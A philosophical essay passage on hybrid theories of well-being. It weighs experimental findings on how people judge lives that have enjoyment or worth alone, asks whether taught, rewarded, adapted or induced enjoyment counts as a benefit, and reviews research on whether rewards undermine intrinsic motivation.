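Sarch claims that, on his theory, nobody with only a tiny amount of success can have an arbitrarily good life, however happy they are. The formula doesn't guarantee this. With an exponent of 0.5, Jerry needs 10,000 units of happiness to reach 100 and overtake Kerry, and a million to reach 1,000. These quantities are huge, but the formula sets no limit on how good his life can be, because any positive power of happiness grows without bound as happiness increases. The version with minimum levels did set a limit, but it also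 produced the jump.

One could reply that Jerry's exponent should be much smaller than 0.5. In his own graph, Sarch sets both thresholds at 1,000 and k at 0.01, which gives a person with no success an exponent of less than 0.0001. Jerry then has no realistic chance of matching Kerry's well-being. However, with an exponent that small, 100 units of happiness and a million units both contribute about 1. That is almost what a joint-necessity theorist would say about Jerry, but Sarch turned to theories with two components partly because he thought that a pleasant life without success could still be worth something.

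## How people judge lives that have only one of the two

No formula can settle whether Jerry benefits at all from enjoying *Trash Magazine*. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have presented similar cases to people who aren't committed to a theory of well-being.

A proper test needs four versions of the same life. The person either enjoys what he does or doesn't, and it is either worthwhile or not. With made-up ratings, three of the rules would give these results:

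| Rule | Neither | Enjoyment only | Worth only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Joint necessity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Mixed | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Under the additive rule, enjoyment adds as much to a worthless life as to a worthwhile one. Under the other two rules, it adds more to the worthwhile life, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Enjoyment and worth both raise the average rating in every row, so finding that both matter doesn't support the additive rule unless the researcher has also looked for an interaction.

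### Wine, rubber bands and the dictionary

*The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2020) reports six experiments in which a total of 2,539 participants judged how meaningful a fictional person's life was. Two of the experiments concerned the person's feelings of interest, engagement and fulfilment, and whether what he did had value for others. Participants thought that either could make a life meaningful on its own, whereas Wolf's theory requires both.

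Two more experiments concerned senseless activities, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In one, participants rated a life of collecting rubber bands about as meaningful as a life of wine connoisseurship. In the other, which had a larger sample and more varied stories, they rated lives with sensible activities as more meaningful, but whether the activity was sensible affected ratings less than whether the person was fulfilled. In both experiments, participants gave fulfilled people higher ratings than unfulfilled ones even when the activity was senseless. On average, the participants were closer to Taylor's view of the happy Sisyphus than to Wolf's.

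The last two experiments concerned morality. Participants denied that people who did morally bad things had meaningful lives, however fulfilled they felt. But they rated fulfilled wrongdoers above unfulfilled ones, and the effect of fulfilment didn't depend on morality. Simple addition can explain both results without treating moral worth as a veto. Suppose that an unfulfilled wrongdoer scores 1 out of 7, that fulfilment adds 1, and that being morally good adds 4. The fulfilled wrongdoer then scores 2, well below the midpoint, although fulfilment raises his score as much as it would raise a good person's. Prinzing and his co-authors call their account the "independent-additive theory" and present it as a rival to hybrid theories.

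It is a clear rival to joint necessity. The mixed rule is harder to exclude because a small interaction is difficult to detect without a very large sample.

### How well a life goes for the person living it

In two of the experiments in *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) described a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. Learning of it affected ratings of whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was "happy", but his feelings had the most influence on ratings for every term. By contrast, according to the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, people in an earlier survey of Haybron's said that a similarly deluded man was happy but did not have well-being.

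The deceived man is more like Amir, whose joy was about a happiness that didn't exist, than like the grass counter. Kneer and Haybron's other two experiments are closer to the table above, because they paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. Feelings had a much larger effect than circumstances, though Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues report in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* that the effect of circumstances was still "sizeable".

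In a design with four versions, feelings can have a larger average effect than circumstances only if people rate the life with good feelings alone above the life with good circumstances alone. Strict joint necessity assigns no well-being to either life, so it predicts that the two effects will be equal. Its defender can answer that the person with bad feelings is miserable, not merely missing some enjoyment, and that misery may be bad for him on any view.

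Bronsteen and his co-authors separated misery from indifference in a study of 1,253 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him. The stories varied Richard's happiness, his success or whether he had wanted this career, and held the other two steady. The average ratings were:

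| What the story varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Wanting this career | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Success | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

People still rate the successful Richard at 5.8 when he goes through life "without feeling strongly either way". They rate him below the midpoint of 4 only when he is sad. This fits the suggestion that well-being and ill-being work differently, and Bronsteen and colleagues speculate that happiness matters most to people's judgements when there is very little of it.

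The indifferent Richard is not quite like the cold pianist, because he had always wanted his career. Another version of Richard had no real desire for the career, but his story didn't take away his happiness. The pianist lacks both desire and happiness, and the study included nobody in her position.

The happy Richard who never succeeds is rated 5.4, but this is weaker evidence against joint necessity than it looks, because success in these stories is largely a matter of talent and recognition. A man who loves painting but isn't very good at it may still be doing something worthwhile, and Darger had no recognition in his lifetime.

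The study found that moving Richard's happiness from low to high changed the ratings more than moving his success did. This interaction was significant (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.11), but it is not the kind that a hybrid theory predicts. To learn whether happiness adds more to a successful life than to an unsuccessful one, the researchers would have needed to include a Richard who is both sad and unsuccessful. If the effects of happiness and success simply add together, his rating should be about 2.6. If success benefits only people who are happy, it should be about 3.9, the same as for the sad Richard who succeeds.

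In a further study with 1,128 participants, Bronsteen and his co-authors compared happiness with success. Some participants read about a famous ballerina in Paris who is unhappy, and others about a happy woman who teaches ballet in a small town. Other versions concerned a doctor and the head of a business. Participants gave the happy but unsuccessful people an average rating of 5.0 and the successful but unhappy ones 3.9. Perceived happiness also predicted the ratings better than perceived success did, with standardised coefficients of 0.57 and 0.20.

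Again, these stories can't show whether the two goods interact, because no character has both or neither. The researchers also concede that they can't be sure the happy teacher is as happy as the ballerina is successful. Few hybrid theorists would call teaching children to dance worthless.

### The nurse who works for the money

A Dutch survey used cases closer to the pianist's. In *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026) asked 2,608 people of working age to each rate three fictional people on how meaningful their lives were and how happy they were. The researchers randomly varied whether the fictional people were strongly dedicated to their work or worked mainly to earn a living, along with their sector, income, gender, and whether they had a partner and children.

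Dedication raised the rating for meaning by 0.58. Compared with working in industrial production, working in healthcare raised it by 0.67 and working in education by 0.60, while finance was rated no higher. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.72, so each of these increases was about a third of a standard deviation or slightly more. Dedication raised the rating for happiness by almost as much (0.53), but healthcare raised it by only 0.16.

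The figure of 0.67 is an average over dedicated nurses and nurses who work only for the money, so it does not show that the effects of sector and dedication simply add up, or that respondents saw meaning in the lives of the second group. If half of the nurses were dedicated, and the sector added 1.34 to their lives and nothing to the lives of the others, the average would still be 0.67. The main equation that Berendsen and colleagues estimated has a term for dedication and a term for each sector, but none for their interaction, so it assumes that the effects are additive. Because they assigned dedication and sector separately, they could add such a term to test whether dedication matters more for a nurse than for a banker.

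### Meaningful, happy and good

The Dutch respondents distinguished meaning from happiness. Having children raised the rating for meaning by 0.30 but barely raised the rating for happiness, and a high income did the reverse. So we can't assume that people would judge the rubber-band collector's well-being by the rule they use for the meaning of his life.

In other surveys, people's answers to different questions about a life are more similar. Saito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating others' well-being*, showed 6,000 people in Japan biographies of fictional celebrities and asked whether each was living a good, a happy and a meaningful life. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. Respondents answered all three questions about the same person, always in the same order, which may have made their answers more alike. The biographies also differed in many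 ways at once, so we can't use the results to work out how feeling and worth combine.

Asking about a "good life" in a survey on well-being is risky, because people may take it partly as a moral question. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) used stories in which a man wronged members of an outgroup with his own society's approval. For a large majority of participants, his bad character greatly reduced how good they thought his life was, but had no effect on how happy they thought he was.

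Moral judgement may affect even whom people call happy. Jonathan Phillips and his collaborators, whose work Bronsteen and colleagues summarise, found that people call someone happier when they think he is morally better, and that academics who study happiness do this too. This conflicts with Kneer and Haybron's result. Whichever result is right, wicked activities are a poor way to test whether worth matters to well-being, because people may give a low rating only because they disapprove. A pointless but harmless activity, like the one with rubber bands, is a better test.

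### What averages and rating scales can hide

The happy, successful Richard scored 6.7 out of 7, so participants had almost no room to rate him higher if they thought the combination of happiness and success deserved something extra. The scale's upper limit can therefore make ratings look additive even when participants follow a mixed rule.

People may also use the rating scale unevenly. Suppose they think the four lives in a test are worth 1, 3, 3 and 9, so that enjoyment triples the value of whatever it accompanies. If they move up one point each time the value triples, their ratings will be 1, 2, 2 and 3, which look additive. People who add could likewise appear to multiply if they used the scale in a different way.

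But no such habit can lead people to give different ratings to two lives they think are equally good, as long as they never give a lower number to a life they think is better. Strict joint necessity implies that enjoyment makes no difference to a worthless life. Prinzing's participants thought that fulfilment made even a senseless life more meaningful, so their ratings are good evidence against joint necessity as an account of how people judge meaning. They are much weaker evidence for addition over the mixed rule.

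Average ratings can also fit an additive pattern when no individual adds enjoyment and worth together. If half the participants cared only about enjoyment, they might rate the four lives in the opening table 2, 6, 2 and 6. If the other half cared only about worth, they might rate them 2, 2, 6 and 6. The averages would be 2, 4, 4 and 6, the same as the additive row, although none of the participants would be a pluralist. Bronsteen and his co-authors gave each participant a single story, so their averages can't show whether individual people count both happiness and success.

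The order of events also matters to people. In *What makes a life meaningful?*, Fuhrer and Cova (2022) studied intuitions about both the shape and the contents of a life. In a 2001 experiment by Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi, participants thought that a very good life that ended abruptly was better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. Parfit similarly preferred fifty excellent years to an endless life of small pleasures.

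Philosophers don't share the public's apparent leaning towards happiness. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Bronsteen and his co-authors cite, 53 per cent of professional philosophers accepted an objective list theory and only 13 per cent accepted hedonism. Philosophers may have different intuitions about particular cases, or they may have the same ones and give them up after thinking about the theories. An objective theorist can say that most people are wrong about what is good for them. It is harder for a hybrid theorist to say this about the rubber-band collector, because the case against counting worthless pleasures relies heavily on the intuition that they do a person no good.

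## Whether taught or induced enjoyment counts

On a joint-necessity view, the cold pianist's playing would start to benefit her as soon as she enjoyed it, because it is already worthwhile. So it seems other people could benefit her by getting her to enjoy it. Some ways of doing this look like education, others more like tampering with her mind.

Imagine five pianists who play equally well and now love playing equally. They differ in how they came to love it:

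- Tessa had a patient teacher who spent ten years showing her what to listen for.
- Simon practised only for the sweets his father gave him, until he noticed that he liked playing.
- Ada wanted to be an engineer, but her family allowed its daughters no career except music. Over the years her wish faded and she came to love the piano.
- Dev felt nothing when he played, so he asked a doctor for a pill that fills him with delight whenever he touches the keys.
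- Mona has an agent who profits from her concerts. He secretly pays people to be fascinated by her playing and to look bored by anything else she tries.

### Four tests

Kagan requires the good itself to cause the pleasure. Dev is a borderline case. His delight begins when he plays, so playing is part of its cause, but he would feel just as delighted if he played the wrong notes.

A stricter test is appreciation, which means enjoying an activity for what makes it good. Dev's delight has nothing to do with how the music sounds, so it is hard to see how the music's worth could help explain a benefit to him.

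In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner argues that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning the happiness of an informed and autonomous person. He isn't a hybrid theorist, since he doesn't require that the source of a person's happiness be worthwhile. He thinks a person's own view of her life has authority over how well it is going, but only if the view is really hers. A view that rests on a false belief or on indoctrination may not be really hers.

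Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, points out that the information requirement in this condition depends on what the person cares about, while the autonomy requirement does not. A man whose wife deceives him is worse off only to the extent that he would mind if he found out. But an indoctrinated woman can't waive the autonomy requirement by saying that she doesn't mind her upbringing, because her upbringing may be the reason she says so.

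The fourth test adapts Dworkin's condition that a person must not have been manipulated into endorsing a change in her life. He thought a change doesn't improve someone's life if the method used to bring it about made her less able to think critically about its merits. Enjoyment passes the test if a person who knew how hers arose, and could think clearly, would endorse the way it did.

The five pianists do roughly as follows:

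| | Cause | Appreciation | Authenticity | Endorsement of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa (teaching) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she was free to disagree | Very likely |
| Simon (sweets) | Not at first | Not at first | Probably | Probably |
| Ada (no other choice) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps not |
| Dev (pill) | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mona (manipulation) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The tests give almost opposite results for Ada and Dev. Ada loves the music for what is good in it, but she had little say in coming to love it. Dev chose his enjoyment freely and with full knowledge, but it has almost nothing to do with the music. A theorist who requires enjoyment to pass all four tests has to deny that either benefits. To choose between the tests, we need to decide whether a benefit depends on a person's contact with what she enjoys or on her control over what she becomes.

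### Playing for sweets

Simon's case is a version of one from Alasdair MacIntyre's work of moral philosophy, *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular desire to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week, and another fifty cents' worth for winning. He plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the child's only reason for playing, they have every reason to cheat if cheating would work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find other reasons in the game itself and want to play well.

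Candy is an *external* good of chess, because there are other ways to get it. People can get an *internal* good only by taking part in a practice and meeting its standards. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, gives tactical awareness and strategic imagination as examples from chess. MacIntyre counts both excellent portraits and the life of a painter as internal goods of portrait painting.

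The point about cheating helps us tell when Simon's enjoyment changed. Suppose his father listens from the next room. When Simon wanted only sweets, he could have played a recording instead and lost nothing. Now that he cares about playing, he would be cheating himself. The sweets explain why he started playing the piano but not what he enjoys about it now, so they are no reason to discount his enjoyment.

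MacIntyre doesn't claim that the change always happens. A child might go on playing for sweets, then for applause, and finally for a fee, as the cold pianist does. Experiments on rewards bear on how common this is. On a joint-necessity view, Simon's early months of practice did him no good in themselves, however useful they turned out.

### Having no other choice

Philosophers call attitudes like Ada's *adaptive preferences*, because they adjust to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this kind of adjustment, which happens without our noticing, from deliberately shaping our desires to fit our circumstances.

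Amartya Sen gave the best-known examples in 1987. A hopeless beggar, a landless labourer or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in "small mercies", but Sen thought it would be a deep ethical mistake to conclude that they have lost little. Sumner's explanation is that they "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", rather than that their values are mistaken (quoted in Petersen 2008, *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*).

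It isn't clear that this applies to Ada, who did form a value of her own before her family wore it down. Petersen notes that Sumner doesn't specify which account of autonomy is correct, so Sumner's theory doesn't settle cases like hers.

If Ada does lack autonomy, she can't provide an authentic view of her life, and Sumner won't correct her view by an objective standard because he thinks that would be patronising. Mathison concludes that Sumner's theory assigns her no level of well-being at all. Suppose Ada's sister had the same upbringing and has hated every minute at the piano. Ada is plainly better off than her sister, but we can't say so if the well-being of both is undefined.

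A hybrid theorist can explain Sen's examples differently. The labourer's small mercies aren't worth very much, and he lacks many other good things. His pleasure in these mercies may benefit him, but it is poor evidence that his life is going well. Sumner has to rely on autonomy here because his theory rules out appeals to worth.

On this approach, adapted preferences needn't all be treated alike. Ada's playing is as worthwhile as Tessa's, and she appreciates it as fully, so it seems to benefit her as much. Her family may still have wronged her, and engineering might have been even better for her. If she has also convinced herself that engineering is tedious, that belief is sour grapes, but her love of Schubert needn't depend on it.

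Donald Bruckner reaches a similarly mixed conclusion in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). He thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of them distinguishes these from the others. But Ada's appraisal could itself result from the years when she had no alternative.

### When the method also produces the approval

Manipulation makes this problem much worse. Mona's agent could also use the same paid friends to persuade her that a little manipulation is harmless. If she then found out what he had done, she would approve. A treatment that made people love both the piano and the treatment itself would guarantee their endorsement, so we would learn nothing by asking them.

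Dworkin's condition is meant for such cases, since the agent has weakened Mona's ability to judge what he did. John Christman made a related proposal in a 1991 article on autonomy and personal history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it, provided nothing interfered with her ability to reflect. Mona would certainly have resisted. But a six-year-old with a good teacher might have resisted too, because he wanted to watch television. So we can't rely on what people would have said before the change unless they were already able to judge it.

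We might instead ask Mona afterwards, but she could change her mind, which is the problem Wilkinson raises. She might be disgusted when she learns the truth at forty, and no longer care at sixty. Sumner says that when we reassess our past in light of new information, our reaction is up to us. Petersen objects that this leaves unclear which later assessment is authoritative. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues more generally that Sumner's description of the conditions of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

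Misery poses another problem. If Mona's agent had secretly trained her to *dread* the piano, her dread would still be bad for her, even though she hadn't come by it autonomously. In a similar example from Petersen, a man points a toy gun at you and counts to ten. Your terror is very bad for you even though it depends on a false belief. Mathison concludes that neither information nor autonomy is a plausible condition for ill-being.

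Sumner could keep both conditions for happiness and drop them for misery, much as a hybrid theorist can require engagement and worth only for benefits. But this would make it harder to explain the autonomy condition by saying that feelings a person didn't form autonomously aren't really *hers*, because Mona's dread would be hers in every relevant way.

If we set authenticity aside, Mona benefits from her playing as long as she loves it for what is good in it. This is easier to accept once we separate it from whether her agent treated her decently. He didn't. It was only luck that his profits depended on something worth loving, and he would have been just as willing to steer her towards something worthless.

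### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

A real case resembles Dev's, although nobody intended to change the patient's taste in music. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Drugs and therapy had not helped enough, so in December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months of treatment, which also included behavioural therapy, his score on a standard scale for the disorder fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

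Music had never been very important to Mr. B. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, whom he preferred. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash, bought all his CDs and DVDs, and never tired of them in the years that followed. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

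The report covers only one patient, and the interruptions were accidental rather than part of a controlled experiment. Mantione and colleagues ask for more research. They doubt that the listening was a new compulsion, because anxiety didn't precede it and Mr. B. felt no discomfort when something prevented him from listening. They give more weight to the possibility that he was responding to his new confidence. He had begun to call himself "Mr. B. II", and he felt like the hero of a film when he played his favourite songs.

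Even if the stimulation caused his new taste, he does surprisingly well on the four tests of whether it counts. The songs caused his pleasure, though they wouldn't have without the electrodes. He could say what moved him, namely the raw, low voice and the fast rhythm, and he preferred the recordings from the seventies and eighties because Cash's voice was fuller by then. (Some of his pleasure may have come from imagining himself as a hero, which is less clearly appreciation of the music.) He had consented to the operation, though not to a change in his musical taste. He also knew about the connection, since he remarked that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation, and he was evidently pleased with his new self.

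The involvement of the nucleus accumbens doesn't count against him, because ordinary musical pleasure involves it too. *Biological principles for music and mental health* cites evidence that the size of a person's response there correlates with how much they like the music. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which people could spend money on clips of unfamiliar songs. Activity in the same region was the main predictor of how much they enjoyed a clip and how much they would pay for it.

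It is more troubling that the taste disappeared when the battery ran out, but plenty of worthwhile enjoyment depends on medical help. A woman whose antidepressants let her enjoy her friends again may lose that enjoyment if she stops taking them, but we don't conclude that the friendships did her no good while she enjoyed them.

Dev's pill is different because it gives him the same delight however he plays. Mr. B. could still tell one recording from another and care about the difference. The stimulation seems to have made him responsive to something in the songs, whereas Dev's pill replaces his response to the music. A drug that sharpened Dev's hearing, so that he began to delight in well-played phrases and find clumsy ones annoying, would be more like a good teacher than like his pill.

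### Educated pleasures

The case for cultivating people's tastes goes back at least to Mill. He held that only pleasure is good in itself, as Sumner reconstructs his argument, but in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he added that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. He thought such people prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, and that the capacity for these is a "very tender plant" that dies if neglected. On this view, Tessa's teacher gave her access to a pleasure she would otherwise have missed, rather than instilling an artificial one.

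A sceptic can reply that ten years of lessons would make anybody prefer Schubert, so Tessa's preference shows only that the lessons worked. Mill has a fairly good answer when training adds a pleasure without removing any. Tessa can still enjoy a catchy pop song, while someone without her training may hear very little in Schubert. But not every change of taste is like this. Mr. B. knew both Johnny Cash and the Rolling Stones well, but which he preferred depended on whether the battery was charged, so his preference is no evidence of which music is better.

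Mill also knew from experience that education can fail. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he describes realising at twenty that he wouldn't be happy even if all his aims for society came about. His teachers had used praise and blame, reward and punishment, to attach pleasure to the right things. He came to think that pleasures attached in this way have no natural tie to their objects, and that the habit of analysis wears them away.

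This suggests why appreciation makes enjoyment more secure. If Simon learns that his father's sweets were a trick to make him practise, the slow movement will sound as good to him as before. Someone who had merely come to associate the piano with treats might lose interest after learning the same thing.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who try to educate themselves in this way. A student may take a music class because she wants to love classical music, though she can't yet see much of what is valuable in it. She may have to promise herself some chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Callard thinks this student can still be acting rationally. She has what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason: she acts on her best grasp of the value so far, knowing that it is inadequate. The chocolate helps her hear something she already suspects is there. A student who takes the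 class for an easy credit isn't trying to learn to love the music.

Callard's student does much to change herself, whereas MacIntyre's chess player wants only candy and Mona doesn't know that anyone is changing her. We can therefore give the student credit for the person she becomes. If Tessa never aspired to anything and went to her lessons simply because they were on Tuesdays, she deserves less credit than Callard's student, but it doesn't follow that her playing benefits her less.

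### Causes that nobody chose

The main argument for ignoring the origins of a taste altogether is that if a taste counted only when we chose what caused it, nobody's tastes would count, because every choice we make reflects tastes we already have. Tessa, for example, didn't choose her parents, her teacher or her sense of pitch.

This argument works against anyone who distrusts Ada's love of music just because it has a history. It works less well against Sumner or Dworkin, who require only that people be able to judge how their influences have shaped them, not that they chose those influences. Good teaching usually improves that ability, whereas what Mona's agent does depends on her not using it.

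This difference disappears in a harder case. *Transformative Choices* points out that a person could be transformed by a pill that scrambles her brain rather than by an experience. Suppose a surgeon could, with a patient's consent, give her exactly the ear, skill and critical judgement that Tessa acquired in ten years. The patient hears everything Tessa hears and can explain it just as well. It is hard to say what she lacks, apart from the memory of the lessons. If well-being depends only on a person's intrinsic properties, as Kagan argued in 1994, the difference in their histories can't make playing better for one than for the other.

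In practice, however, how an enjoyment arose is good evidence of what the person is enjoying. Nobody can buy an ear for music like Tessa's, and someone who has studied with a teacher for ten years is more likely to be enjoying what is good in the music than someone who started taking a pill last week. This is a reason to ask about an enjoyment's origin, even if the origin itself makes no difference to the benefit.

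### Shogenji on reshaping your own values

In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Shogenji (2025) argues that people should sometimes deliberately change what they enjoy, but his argument does not appeal to worth. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values then. Valuing can mean desiring something, enjoying it or believing that it is good. He rejects hybrid theories because their lists of good things look arbitrary, and because they can imply that something a person loves does nothing for her.

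If our own values determine our well-being, it is puzzling how any of them could be bad for us. Shogenji answers that the way we live changes our values. He imagines someone who can choose between becoming a modestly successful musician and living in idle indulgence, and currently values both equally. Musicians tend to grow fonder of their work, partly because they spend time with other musicians, while the idler gradually becomes bored.

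Let W(x | y) be how good life x is according to the values the person would have while living life y. With made-up numbers:

- W(music | music) = 8
- W(idleness | idleness) = 4
- W(music | idleness) = 2

The idler is bored, but he also hates discipline, so he rates his own life at 4 and a musician's at 2. Shogenji thinks we should instead judge each life by the values the person would have while living it. The idler would rate the musician's life at 8 if he were living it, so that life is better. In Shogenji's sense, a person has defective values if another available life would have scored higher by this measure. To correct them, she might seek out people who love music, learn more about it, and begin with pieces she can manage. Ideally she will come to enjoy the practising as well as the concerts.

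Such comparisons are harder than the numbers make them look, because the two scores reflect different sets of values. Shogenji accepts that many cases have no answer. A person's life as a musician and their life as a philosopher might be equally free of regret without being equally good. He thinks music and idleness are easier to compare because one leads to satisfaction and the other to dissatisfaction.

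Shogenji therefore favours induced enjoyment and has no objection in principle to any of the five methods. He recommends keeping our values malleable so that we can adapt quickly when something turns out to be unattainable, and by that standard Ada looks more like an example to follow than a victim. He would warn Mona only about consequences, because false beliefs tend to cause trouble later.

But his preference for music depends on the idler's boredom, and Mr. B. listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash for years without getting bored. If stimulation could keep the idler from getting bored too, W(idleness | idleness) might rise to 9, and idleness would then be the better choice under Shogenji's theory. The same would be true of counting grass if stimulation had the same effect on the grass counter. Shogenji could accept this, since he doesn't use intuitions about cases to assess theories.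 People who turned to hybrid theories because of the grass counter will see it as a reason to keep requiring that the activity be worthwhile.

Requiring the activity to be worthwhile doesn't remove every problem of this kind. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, describes a man with a happy and fulfilling life who could take a pill that would make him even better off by every measure based on his own attitudes. Suppose such a pill would make Tessa indifferent to the piano and give her an even greater love of the organ, which is just as worthwhile and which she would play just as well. Most hybrid theories, including Shogenji's, then imply that the pill would be good for her. She could agree and still refuse it, because she loves the piano and doesn't play it for the sake of her own well-being.

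## Whether rewards weaken interest in an activity

Simon practised the piano for sweets and came to love it, but the cold pianist has played for money all her life and has never loved it. A hybrid theory can't predict which outcome is more likely. But if a person has to enjoy an activity to benefit from it, a parent or employer who offers a reward could create or destroy the benefit without changing how worthwhile the activity is.

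People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate reward. Around 1970, many psychologists assumed that the two kinds of motivation add up. On that view, people paid to do something they like would do more of it, then return to their original level when the payment stopped. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, suspected that they would fall below that level. Psychologists now call this the undermining effect, or overjustification.

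### Deci's puzzles

Deci reported three small experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico accept Deci's theory, but in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) they describe his work in detail and are frank about the experiments' faults.

In the best-known experiment, 24 students came to three sessions on different days to work on Soma, a puzzle in which you fit blocks together to match a picture. In the middle of each session the experimenter made an excuse and left for eight minutes. During this "free-choice period", the students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while Deci secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Half the students were never paid. The other half earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and before the third they learned that the budget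 had run out.

The average times in the free-choice periods, in seconds, were:

| | First session | Third session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the second session | 248 | 199 | –50 |
| Never paid | 214 | 242 | +28 |

The two changes differ by 77.6 seconds, as Lavorata (2013) reports in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*. She calls the drop significant, but Ryan and colleagues say it was only marginally significant. They also say the unpaid group lost a little interest, although Deci's averages show a rise. Before anyone was paid, the students who were going to earn money happened to spend 34 seconds longer on the puzzles than the unpaid students, so over two-fifths of the difference comes from where the groups started. With twelve people in each group, some of the paid students' decline could just be an unusually keen group becoming more typical.

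Deci's next experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines. For three weeks, one team got 50 cents per headline. Deci timed the work of both teams, who thought he was a supervisor. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved after the payments stopped and tended to miss more shifts. But teammates affect one another, so the experiment is close to a comparison of just two subjects. Speed is also an odd measure of interest, since someone who loves writing headlines might spend longer on a good one.

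The last experiment repeated the first with praise instead of money. Some students heard that they had done very well or, if they failed a puzzle, that it was hard and they had been making good progress. Their interest held steady, while interest fell among the students who got no praise.

Ryan and colleagues admit that a top journal would almost certainly reject these results today. They think the paper mattered because it gave psychologists a way to measure interest by what people do when nobody is rewarding them.

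### Children who already liked drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better experiment in 1973, at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. They watched which children chose to draw with felt-tip pens during free play, and used only those who already liked it. This left 69 children, aged 40 to 64 months, and the final comparison included 51 of them.

The researchers assigned the children to three groups at random. Each child then drew for a few minutes with an adult. Children in one group agreed to draw in order to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Another group got the same certificate afterwards without having known about it, and the remaining children got nothing. One to two weeks later the pens were back in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing:

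- expected certificate: 8.59 per cent
- no certificate: 16.73 per cent
- unexpected certificate: 18.09 per cent.

The first two figures are shares of playing time, not percentages of children who stayed interested, as Lavorata describes them. On average, then, children who had drawn for a certificate later drew about half as much as the others. Drawing *in order to* get the certificate seems to have reduced their interest. The certificate itself can't have done so, because the children who got one as a surprise drew as much as those who got nothing.

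This experiment improves on Deci's because the researchers measured interest on a different day, in an ordinary classroom, with no experimenter to impress. It also concerns an activity that the children enjoyed before anybody tried to encourage them, which is the kind that matters most to a hybrid theorist.

### Two explanations

Lepper and his colleagues explained their result with an idea from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who thought that people learn about their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do and why. A girl who has drawn for a certificate can explain her drawing by the certificate alone, so she concludes, perhaps wrongly, that she isn't so fond of drawing.

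Deci's cognitive evaluation theory, which doesn't require a person to draw any conclusion about herself, holds that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational one. Being paid a dollar per puzzle can make a student feel that somebody else is in charge of what he is doing, which reduces his sense of autonomy and with it his interest. But he can also learn from a reward that he is good at puzzles, which increases his sense of competence and his interest. Whether his interest goes up or down depends on which aspect is more prominent.

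This theory can explain why money and praise have different effects. It also fits Deci's 1972 finding that students did not lose interest in the puzzles when he paid them just for turning up. But praise can be controlling too. In 1983, Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner found that praise increased interest only when they gave it in a way that informed people instead of pressuring them.

The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment. Lepper and Greene found in 1975 that children also lost some interest in an activity if an adult had watched them do it. Deci could say that being watched feels controlling, but a child might equally infer that she had been playing only because someone was watching.

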